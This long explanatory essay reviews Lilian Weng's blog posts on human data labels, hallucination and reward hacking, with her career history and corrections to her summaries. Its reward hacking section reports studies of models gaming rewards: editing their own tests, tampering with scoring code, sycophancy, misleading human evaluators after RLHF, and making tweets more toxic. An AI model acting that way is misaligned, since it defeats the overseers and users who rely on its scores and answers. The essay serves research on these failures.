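# Lilian Weng's Lil'Log posts on human data, hallucination, reward hacking and reasoning, 2024–2025

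## Lilian Weng, the blog and its readers

Lil'Log is the personal blog of Lilian Weng, an AI researcher who led safety work at OpenAI and later co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Weng has published there since 2017, mostly long reviews of machine learning research. Four of these posts, from February 2024 to May 2025, deal with problems in training large language models (LLMs) and relying on what they write. "Thinking about High-Quality Human Data" covers the human labels used in training. "Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs" is about models that make up facts. "Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning" covers models that earn a high score without doing the task, and "Why We Think" covers the gains from letting a model work longer on a question before answering.

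### Notes kept in public

In *Welcome to Lil’Log*, on the blog's home page, Weng calls the posts "learning notes" and jokes that the grammar mistakes show how much ChatGPT had to do with them. On her GitHub sponsorship page, *Become a sponsor to Lilian*, she asks readers to help with the next snack purchase. In 爱范儿's Chinese profile *刚刚，北大校友翁荔官宣离职，AI 时代最好的对齐是照顾好自己* (2026), the writer recalls her saying that explaining a concept clearly is the best way to check whether you understand it. The posts do read that way, though they are more substantial than "notes" suggests, with estimated reading times on the blog of 20, 29, 37 and 40 minutes for the four.

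A post usually opens with a definition, and Weng will narrow a term that the field uses loosely. "Hallucination" had come to mean almost any mistake by a model. She limits it to fabricated output and distinguishes two types, based on whether the output should have matched the text the user supplied or the data the model was trained on. She then sets out a taxonomy and goes through the papers under each heading one at a time, explaining what the researchers did and often reproducing their figures and equations. The post ends with a reference list and a ready-made citation for the post itself.

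Weng gives her own opinions little space, a sentence or two at a time. In the opening of the reward hacking post, she calls it "pretty concerning" that models learn to rewrite the tests meant to check their code, and guesses that such behavior is a major obstacle to deploying more autonomous systems. In the post on human data, she remarks that researchers all agree good data matters but seem to prefer working on models. A newcomer can get an overview of a field from a post in under an hour, but it is harder to learn how far to trust each paper, because small and large experiments tend to get about the same amount of space.

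Weng sometimes updates old posts. Her post on training very large models has a note dated March 2022 about a method she had added. In January 2023 she rebuilt a 2020 survey of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, at about twice its old length. None of the four posts had an update note in its opening when the home page was copied in June 2026, so it is safest to treat each as a record of what one well-read researcher knew about on the date at the top.

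### How a language model gets its training

Weng writes for people who already know how developers build these systems, and all four posts depend on it.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. Training minimizes the loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a p of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The text doesn't need labels, which is why this stage can use so much of it. But the formula doesn't reward truth as such,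 so if a falsehood turns up often enough in the training text, the model lowers its loss by predicting it.

A pretrained model continues text, so when given a question it may produce five more instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with good answers that people wrote. The training formula stays the same, so the change in behavior comes from the examples, and sloppy ones do real damage at this stage.

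The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning means training on a score instead of on examples to copy. Writing a model answer is slow, whereas most people can say fairly quickly which of two answers they like better, so RLHF starts from comparisons:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. The developers fit a second model, the reward model, to many such choices. It gives each answer a number r, and in the usual set-up the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean 50%. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of three about 95%.
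3. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the third step, developers normally subtract a penalty from the reward r, so that training maximizes r − β·KL. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their values before this stage, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. Developers add the penalty because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of answers, and its scores become unreliable when the language model's answers differ too much from those.

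Training optimizes a proxy reward, while the gold reward measures what the designers want. In RLHF, the two can differ because people sometimes prefer an answer that only sounds right, and because the reward model sometimes mispredicts what people prefer. Reward hacking is when a model exploits these flaws, or flaws in the environment, to get a high reward without doing the intended task.

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final number is correct or the code passes its tests. These checks matter most for "Why We Think", which discusses models that write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Developers can reward these models for the answer that follows. The computation a model uses while answering is called test-time compute. Automatic checks close some loopholes but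 leave others open, since some models edit their own tests.

### Which job went with which post

Weng worked on networks and robotics before she turned to language models. Her doctoral work at Indiana University Bloomington, according to 爱范儿, was on networks and the spread of information through social media. She joined OpenAI in 2018, when the blog was already running, and her first big project there was Dactyl, a robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's cube. According to 虎嗅's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026), the project used reinforcement learning with heavily randomized training conditions and no real-world training data. She therefore had practical experience with reinforcement learning well before she wrote her review of reward hacking.

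From 2021 she led applied research, including work on classifiers for harmful content. *The power of continuous learning*, an OpenAI interview from December 2022, still places her in Applied AI Research. After GPT-4's release in 2023 she formed the company's Safety Systems team, which had more than 80 people when she left, according to 爱范儿. OpenAI made her vice president of research and safety in August 2024. The posts on human data and hallucination came out before that promotion, while she was running Safety Systems.

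She resigned three months later. The week after she announced it, Transformer's newsletter piece *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* (November 2024) listed her among the safety-minded people leaving the company. Some of the others left in something like protest, but Weng did not publicly criticize OpenAI, as 虎嗅 points out. The Next Web reported that Johannes Heidecke took over safety systems from her.

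Her last day at OpenAI was 15 November, and the reward hacking post is dated 28 November, so she must have done a good part of the reading for the 37-minute survey while still employed there. Thinking Machines Lab did not yet publicly exist. Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* reports that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 with a group that included Weng and John Schulman. 爱范儿 gives the same February date, but also says that twenty months had passed between the founding and late July 2026, which points to November 2024. Perhaps the founders had started work before they announced the company.

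"Why We Think" came out on 1 May 2025, when Weng was a co-founder of Thinking Machines. It opens by thanking Schulman for "super valuable feedback and direct edits". Schulman had helped found OpenAI, had left for Anthropic in August 2024, and had since joined Weng at Thinking Machines. He also co-wrote one of the papers cited in the post's first sentence, Cobbe and colleagues (2021). There is nothing improper in that, but it means he edited a review that covers some of his own research.

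| Post | Date | Weng's position |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about High-Quality Human Data | 5 February 2024 | OpenAI, head of Safety Systems |
| Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs | 7 July 2024 | OpenAI, head of Safety Systems |
| Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning | 28 November 2024 | Had left OpenAI; no new employer announced |
| Why We Think | 1 May 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab, co-founder |
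| Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement | 4 July 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab, co-founder |

Reposts that label the last two of the four posts as OpenAI's are therefore wrong. The label would be misleading on the first two as well, since Weng published them on her own site. When OpenAI wanted to publish her Lil'Log post on training large models in 2022, Weng and a colleague wrote a separate, shorter and improved version for the company's blog.

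Weng is now back at OpenAI. In late July 2026 she told colleagues that she was leaving Thinking Machines because the stress and workload had gone "beyond what my health can sustain physically", according to the farewell note quoted in Constantin's *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026). Constantin dates the announcement to Tuesday 28 July. 虎嗅 dates the letter to the 27th and gives the 28th as her last working day, which fits 爱范儿's report that the letter referred to "tomorrow". By Wednesday the 29th OpenAI had confirmed her return. The move is consistent with her health reasons for leaving, because she had asked to give up the co-founder's job. She wanted a more focused position, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). At OpenAI she leads a team that supports internal research, including work on recursive self-improvement, the use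 of AI to build better AI. As of December 2026, no change to this role had been reported.

Weng had written about the subject on her blog before she took the job. In June 2026 the newest post was still "Why We Think", which was more than a year old. On 4 July she published *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (2026). A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, files and a sequence of steps to follow. The post starts with definitions, as Lil'Log posts generally do. It gives I. J. Good's 1965 definition of a machine that could design better machines and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 definition of the feedback loop that would result.

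### Who reads it

爱范儿 ranks Lil'Log among the most widely circulated personal technical blogs in AI and says some university courses list its posts as reference material. The article names no courses and gives no figures. It is also a warm piece about someone who had just resigned, so one might give its claims slightly less weight. The newsletter Latent Space reported that the July 2026 post was widely referenced within days of its release, and that people took from it the idea that self-improvement may come through the harness rather than through a model rewriting its own weights. That shows Weng still had an audience after fourteen months away, but it is little evidence of how the four earlier posts were received.

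LangChain, a company that makes tools for building software on top of language models, has used Weng's posts on reward hacking, hallucination and video generation as sample documents in a tutorial. The program that developers build in the tutorial downloads the posts, splits them into passages, and has a model find the right passage to answer a question about types of reward hacking. Developers can complete the tutorial without reading the posts themselves. The reward hacking post has also had at least one long response, a follow-up essay by Deng and Yang.

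None of this shows whether the posts are right. A lecturer may assign a survey because it is clear and free, and a tutorial writer may pick one because it is long and has clear headings. Lil'Log has no referees. Weng thanks friends and colleagues for comments, but she alone chooses which papers to include and how to describe them, and for most of the period she was a senior figure at companies with a commercial interest in the conclusions. Judging how well she did requires comparing her summaries with the papers.

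## The 2024 posts on human labels and on invented facts

### Careful work that machine learning can assist

In *Thinking about High-Quality Human Data*, Weng (2024) accepts that machine learning can help clean up labels, but thinks good data mostly comes from "attention to details and careful execution" by the people who collect it. She splits the work into three steps: designing the task, choosing and training the raters, and collecting and combining their labels. Machine learning helps mainly with the last step, which takes up nearly the whole post. The post has only a few sentences of sensible advice on writing guidelines or training raters.

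Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, cite a Bloomberg report that the labeling company Scale AI expected sales of $2 billion in 2025, up from about $870 million in 2024.

Weng opens her post on human data with a 1907 report in *Nature* that visitors to a livestock show had guessed the weight of an ox, and that the median guess came very close. The ox had a true weight, but there may be no correct answer when raters disagree about whether a joke is hateful. Much of the post deals with that difficulty.

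The simplest check on raters is how often they agree, but two people can agree a lot by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters agree on 90 of 100 items. If each marks half the items "safe", p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. If each marks 90% "safe", p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Weng warns that the correction may be too strong when one label dominates. A safety team whose material is mostly harmless can therefore get a low kappa even when its raters are decent.

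### When raters should disagree

Low agreement between raters is a problem only if the dataset builder wanted them to agree. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) ask dataset builders to decide in advance whether they want agreement. Under the descriptive paradigm, raters give their own opinions, as in a survey. Under the prescriptive paradigm, they all apply one written standard regardless of their own opinions, which suits a company that wants a model to enforce its content policy.

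They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts, with 60 raters in three groups of 20. One group said whether they personally found each post hateful, another followed detailed guidelines, and the third had only a short definition of hate speech. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.20 for personal opinion, 0.78 with the detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. Asking people to apply a standard therefore does little for agreement unless you write the standard out in detail.

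Weng's summary table wrongly lists an inability to "consistently encode one specific belief" among the drawbacks of the prescriptive paradigm. Encoding one belief consistently is the paradigm's purpose. Röttger and colleagues made that criticism of datasets whose builders had chosen neither paradigm.

The choice matters a great deal for safety labels. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared safety experts' and 104 crowd raters' judgments of the same 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. Weng reports agreement rates ranging from 0.96 on violence and gore to 0.25 on personal topics, but these figures are correlations between the experts' labels and the average crowd rating. Some topics had very few conversations, and the 0.25 was not statistically significant. The firmer result is that the crowd's majority disagreed with the experts on 34% of conversations,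 including 30% where the crowd said "safe" and the experts said "unsafe".

Wang and colleagues think some of this gap comes from company policies that crowd workers may not know. For example, the experts flagged a cheerful chat about Fourth of July fireworks because it discussed regulated goods. Better guidelines could presumably close that part of the gap, but they would not settle cases like the chat in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully went along. Among Black raters, 71% called that exchange unsafe, compared with 44% of White raters. A mostly White pool could easily have outvoted the Black raters, and someone has to decide in advance whether that would be acceptable.

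One technical answer that Weng covers is jury learning. A model learns to predict how each rater would label a text based on the rater's background, but the developer still has to choose the make-up of the jury. Later work has made the problem look bigger. Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar (2025) point out in *DiaSafety-CC* that raters from different cultures can give the same dialogue different safety labels. According to *Annotation alignment* (2024), GPT-4's safety ratings tracked the average human rating better than the median human rater's did. That makes a model a tempting replacement for human raters, but only if the developer wants their average rating.

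### Finding the wrong labels

Software can look for labeling mistakes by tracking how a model learns the labels. If someone labels a photo of a bird "dog", the other bird photos push the model toward "bird" while this label pushes it toward "dog". *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss et al., 2020) measures that conflict with the area under the margin (AUM). A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. The margin is the logit of the example's assigned label minus the highest logit among the other classes, and the AUM is the average margin over all passes through the data. Correct labels tend to have a high AUM, and wrong ones a low or negative AUM.

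How low is too low varies between datasets, so the researchers plant deliberate errors to compare against:

1. From N examples in c classes, pick N/(c + 1) at random and give them the label of a fake class that does not exist. With 45,000 images in 10 classes, that means about 4,090 images.
2. Train the model on everything and record each example's AUM. Stop at the first scheduled cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), before the model memorizes the hard cases.
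3. Find the AUM below which 99% of the fake-class examples fall.
4. Flag every other example at or below that value.
5. Repeat with different fake-class examples, in order to check the ones that carried the fake label the first time.

Weng leaves out the early stop and the repeat. Anyone following her version would never check the relabeled images, and might train so long that the model also learns the wrong labels.

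The method works very well on random errors. Pleiss and colleagues gave 40% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, random labels. Ordinary training on this data produced a test error of 43.3%. Removing the flagged images cut that to 12.5%, close to the 9.7% they got by training only on correctly labeled images. Gains on real data were smaller. On a set of web images, the method removed 17.8% of the data and error fell from 21.4% to 19.8%. On ImageNet, which has much more careful labels, it made no real difference.

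The cleaning method does poorly when the same mistake recurs. When the researchers changed 40% of labels, always replacing a given class with the same wrong one, cleaning the data reduced error only from 43.7% to 41.3%. They expect such extreme cases to be rare, but a badly worded guideline would produce this kind of error because every rater would follow it. That supports Weng's view that good data depends mostly on the earlier, human steps.

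Weng misdescribes a related method. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a model classified an example correctly during training and later got it wrong. Weng calls the "forgettable" examples "redundant", but the redundant ones are the unforgettable examples, which the model never gets wrong once it has learned them. Toneva and colleagues removed 30% of CIFAR-10, starting with the least forgotten images, without hurting accuracy. Anyone who followed Weng's description would throw away the most useful training data, but it is probably a slip, since she gets this right a few lines later.

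The forgotten examples do include many bad ones. When the researchers randomly changed 20% of the labels, none of the changed examples was unforgettable. An example that the model keeps forgetting may be valuable or wrong, and the forgetting count alone doesn't show which.

### What counts as made up

A model can make things up even if its training labels are perfect. In *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs*, Weng (2024) sets aside in-context hallucination, where the output conflicts with the user's own text, and focuses on extrinsic hallucination, where the output isn't grounded in the training data. Searching the whole training set for every answer would be impractical, so she uses world knowledge in its place, and the practical test is whether outside sources can verify the output. A model therefore has to be factual and admit when it doesn't know.

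Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, reject that kind of substitution. They define an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data, and treat factual accuracy separately. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. The Paris games have since made that wrong, but it matches the training data, so they count it as a factual error and not a hallucination, though it would fail Weng's test.

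The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, since looking things up helps with stale knowledge and teaching a model to decline helps with invention. One of the HalluLens tests asks about things that don't exist, where the only good response is to decline. HalluLens has the cleaner definition, but it is harder to apply because outsiders rarely know what a commercial model trained on. Bang and colleagues get around this by assuming that the training data includes Wikipedia. They also found wrong reference answers in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that Weng describes at length, and concluded that the test had become too easy because it had leaked into training data.

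### Teaching a model facts it does not know

Fine-tuning data can make a model hallucinate more even when every answer in it is true. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first worked out what PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, already knew. They put each factual question to it with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time they recorded its top answer, built from the likeliest next token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. That gave four categories:

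| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Top answer always right | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Top answer sometimes right | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Top answer never right, but a sampled answer sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures and tested it on other questions. It learned Unknown facts slowly. If they stopped training when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, the Unknown examples did no harm, mainly because the model had not yet learned many of them. When they trained longer on a set of only Unknown facts, overall accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% at the end, and accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Training only on MaybeKnown facts gave the best results, better even than training only on HighlyKnown ones.

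Weng writes that the model starts to hallucinate once it has learned most of the Unknown examples, which suggests a tipping point. Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy declines more steadily as the model learns these examples. Their fitted formula for accuracy is 36.9, plus 7.3 times the share of the dataset made up of Known examples the model has learned, minus 8.3 times the share made up of Unknown examples it has learned.

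They tested one model on short questions and used wrong answers as a proxy for hallucination, so the numbers may not carry over to essays or to today's models. Other work supports the basic finding, however. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts, which would explain the damage to old facts. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 kept their fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining. A rater can therefore write a correct, well-researched answer and still make the model worse.

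### Checking long answers

A short question has one right answer, but a biography can contain fifty claims. FActScore, a 2023 method, splits an answer into single facts and gives the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. A model can score 100% on this by making one safe claim. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, also splits the answer, but uses a language model to run several Google searches on each fact and judge the results. Its score, F1@K, takes length into account too. With S supported facts, N unsupported facts and K as the number of facts a reader would want:

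- Precision: P = S / (S + N)
- Recall: R = min(S / K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose an answer has 40 supported and 10 unsupported facts, and K is 64. Precision is 40/50 = 0.80, recall is 40/64 = 0.625, and F1@K is about 0.70. Cutting the 10 unsupported facts would raise F1@K to 0.77.

Recall should count only supported facts, because otherwise a model could raise its score by making things up. The formula in *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) counts all facts, supported or not. It gives the same answer 0.79, and cutting the unsupported facts would lower the score to 0.77. This may be a mistake in the write-up, since Huang and Chen say they took the metric from Wei and colleagues.

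Asking for longer answers makes them less precise in any case. Weng notes that in the FActScore experiments, facts mentioned later in an answer were more often wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested three explanations for the loss of precision. They found that it happens mainly because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. Early errors leading to later ones, and the length of the text itself, mattered less.

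Weng also reports that SAFE works better than human annotators at a twentieth of the cost, because it agreed with them on 72% of facts and was judged right in 76% of the disagreements. Out of 100 facts, that makes 28 disagreements, with SAFE right in about 21 and the humans in about 7. This is a big lead if the disagreements were judged correctly, and SAFE is cheap enough to be very useful. But "better than humans" is too strong, because a careful fact-checker would be harder to beat than one group of annotators. The figures also don't cover facts on which SAFE and the annotators made the same mistake. Huang and Chen built a similar checker that searched Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts of supported facts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but its counts of unsupported facts only at 0.82. Automatic checkers thus seem less consistent on errors, which are what they most need to find.

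### Getting a model to admit ignorance

A model can answer "I don't know" at the right times only if something in it tracks how likely it is to be right. Calibration measures this. If a well-calibrated model gives 70% confidence to 100 answers, about 70 are right. Weng cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and that RLHF made calibration worse. Multiple choice is an easy case, since the model only has to spread its confidence over a few given answers. For free text, Weng covers methods that put the same question to a model several times and check whether the answers agree. If a model has invented a paper, it will often name different authors each time.

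The second half of the post is about remedies. RARR searches for evidence after the model has answered and edits whatever the evidence contradicts, while Self-RAG trains a model to decide when to look something up. WebGPT and GopherCite train models to cite their sources. In Chain-of-Verification, which needs no outside documents, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, and answers those separately so that it doesn't repeat the draft's mistakes. Other methods adjust how the model picks its words, or fine-tune it to prefer the more factual of two answers. FLAME, an example of the last approach, got poor results when it used answers based on retrieved documents as the preferred examples. Weng suspects that the documents contained facts new to the model, which would fit what Gekhman and colleagues found. She mostly reports each project's own results on its own tests, so a developer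 can't use the survey to determine which remedy works best.

Most of these methods aim to make answers more factual. Gekhman and colleagues also tried a simpler method for the other requirement, that a model admit when it doesn't know. They replaced the answer to every Unknown training example with "I don't know". Their ordinary model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The retrained model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, right answers fell from 43 to about 36, but wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22. Most people would prefer the retrained model, but it scores lower on a test that counts only right answers.

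In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring is a major reason the problem persists. If a wrong answer gets zero, the same as "I don't know", a guess with probability p of being right still averages p points. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only when p is above t. With t at 0.5, the deduction is one point, and the two models above would get −14 and about +14. Weng had asked for models that admit ignorance, but had not discussed how the tests discourage it.

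## The November 2024 post on reward hacking

A model that guesses because a test gives no credit for "I don't know" is exploiting a badly designed score. Weng's next Lil'Log post covers the general problem.

### What counts as a hack

Weng calls it reward hacking whenever an agent gets a high score through flaws in the reward instead of by doing the task. In the racing game Coast Runners, for example, a boat got extra points for hitting green blocks along the track. It went in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

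An agent can also interfere with the reward mechanism, such as by editing the code that computes its score. Researchers call this reward tampering, and some of them keep it separate from reward hacking. Unlike the boat, which stayed within the rules of its game, a tampering agent changes the rules. Weng briefly notes the disagreement and counts tampering as a kind of hacking, without really arguing for it. The broad definition is convenient, but it means a single "hacking rate" can cover both padded essays and rewritten scoring code, even though rewriting the code is much more alarming.

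Weng's definition is also looser than a formal one cited in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Under the formal definition, optimizing the proxy must make the true reward worse. For Weng, it is enough that the score goes up and the task doesn't get done.

Weng calls reward hacking "closely related" to spurious correlation, where a model relies on a feature that merely tends to accompany the right answer. If every wolf in the training photos stands in snow, a model meant to tell wolves from huskies may just learn to detect snow. Weng mentions the link only briefly, but Deng and Yang (2024) took her remark as the starting point for an essay, published less than four weeks later, on what they call data-induced reward hacking, where the loophole is in the data rather than the environment. If people happened to prefer the longer answers in a dataset, a model can learn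 to write at length instead of writing well, even without trial and error. This extension is useful because it means developers may need to fix the dataset as well as the reward. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* later similarly treated wordiness, an agreeable tone and flattery as shortcuts of one type.

### Better agents, worse results

Weng expects hacking to become more common as models improve, since a weak agent may never find the loophole. Her main evidence comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability, mostly by changing the size of the network.

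In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let the car they controlled merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Average speed rose because most of the cars were already on the highway, but the average commute got longer because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

Weng writes that more capable agents tend to get a similar or higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. That is fair as a tendency, but the true reward fell for only five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain level of capability, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Weng doesn't mention these transitions, though they are arguably the most worrying result, because a developer who tested only smaller models would get little warning of them. She also writes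 that more accurate observations improved the proxy reward, but Pan and colleagues found no clear effect.

The fifth case is debatable, because many patients would not regard a lower health risk at a higher cost as misalignment. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment. Pan and colleagues counted the result as misalignment because larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin.

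Pan and colleagues checked whether proxy rewards correlated with the true reward, and found that hacking still occurred where the correlation was clearly positive. Checking for correlation is therefore not a reliable way to catch bad proxies early.

### How far to push a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, and optimized a language model against the proxies.

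The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling: the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The distance from the original model then depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first and β how strongly further optimization backfires. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.3:

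| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would continue long past the peak at about 43. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still held. They found a similar formula for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

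This gives some precision to Goodhart's law, which Weng quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She lists four variants of the law, and Gao and colleagues relate their results to them:

- **Regressional.** The proxy is the true quality plus noise, so picking high scores partly means picking lucky ones. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, only half of the apparent gain is real. But the gold reward would still rise with the proxy, if more slowly, so noise of this kind can't explain the fall.
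- **Extremal.** Optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model trained on. Longer answers may have been better in the training data, for example, and the reward model goes on rewarding length past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues think this causes most of the fall, which β captures.
- **Causal.** Length may go along with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Making an answer longer then does nothing for its quality.
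- **Adversarial.** The model manipulates the proxy. The models of 2022 were too weak for that, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down once models could do it.

Weng reports that larger language models "overoptimize less", which wrongly suggests that scaling up eases the problem. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes and found that they overoptimize about equally. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same too. Weng correctly reports that the KL penalty developers normally use in RLHF worked no better than early stopping in these experiments, although Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their training settings.

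*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and that correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization in those methods. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of data. Performance grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. More optimization therefore stops helping once K exceeds log M, and doubling log M requires squaring M, for example going from a thousand comparisons to a million.

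### Answers that only look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, because a reward model used in place of human judges can't show whether optimization fools people. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and students had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests.

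For the stories, they tried two reward models, a general one fitted to votes on the model comparison site Chatbot Arena and one fitted to judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, which roughly imitated how the students checked it. Weng mentions only the Chatbot Arena model.

| | Stories, general reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programming |
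|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After RLHF, the models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. One wrong program written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but it was clearly laid out and the evaluator could find the mistake.

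Wen and colleagues stress that the models became misleading without anyone intending it, and Weng repeats this. It now looks doubtful that ordinary RLHF has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story. Since the model could hardly learn to answer correctly under this setup, it is not surprising that it learned to be persuasive.

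When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model and a chain of thought, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the hacking did not return, so the cuts alone don't explain the original result. They re-ran only the version with the general reward model and used no human evaluators. Wen told them that the reward model wasn't given the story because human judges in earlier work hadn't been given it either, but the original paper doesn't mention this. Wen and colleagues' figures still show that training can make a model better at fooling people, but they are weak evidence that a competent developer's RLHF would do so.

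Weng also describes separate evidence of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that AI assistants judged an argument more favorably if the user claimed to like it, and sometimes abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. According to Weng, agreement with the user's beliefs best predicted which answer people chose in the human preference data they analyzed. A reward model that predicted people's choices perfectly would therefore still reward sycophancy.

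Replacing the human rater with a language model brings other biases. In the experiments Weng covers, GPT-4 favored whichever answer came first, ChatGPT favored whichever came second, and models tended to prefer their own summaries. *One Bias After Another* reports that five high-quality reward models still had biases involving length, sycophancy, overconfidence and answer order. Hacking can even occur without training, when a model revises its work in response to feedback, which Weng calls in-context reward hacking. In one experiment, a model that rewrote tweets to get more engagement also made them more toxic. She reports that the problem was worse when a smaller model judged an essay, and when larger models wrote tweets. These results are probably compatible, since a judge is easier to fool when it is weak or when the writer is strong.

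### From flattery to rewriting the reward

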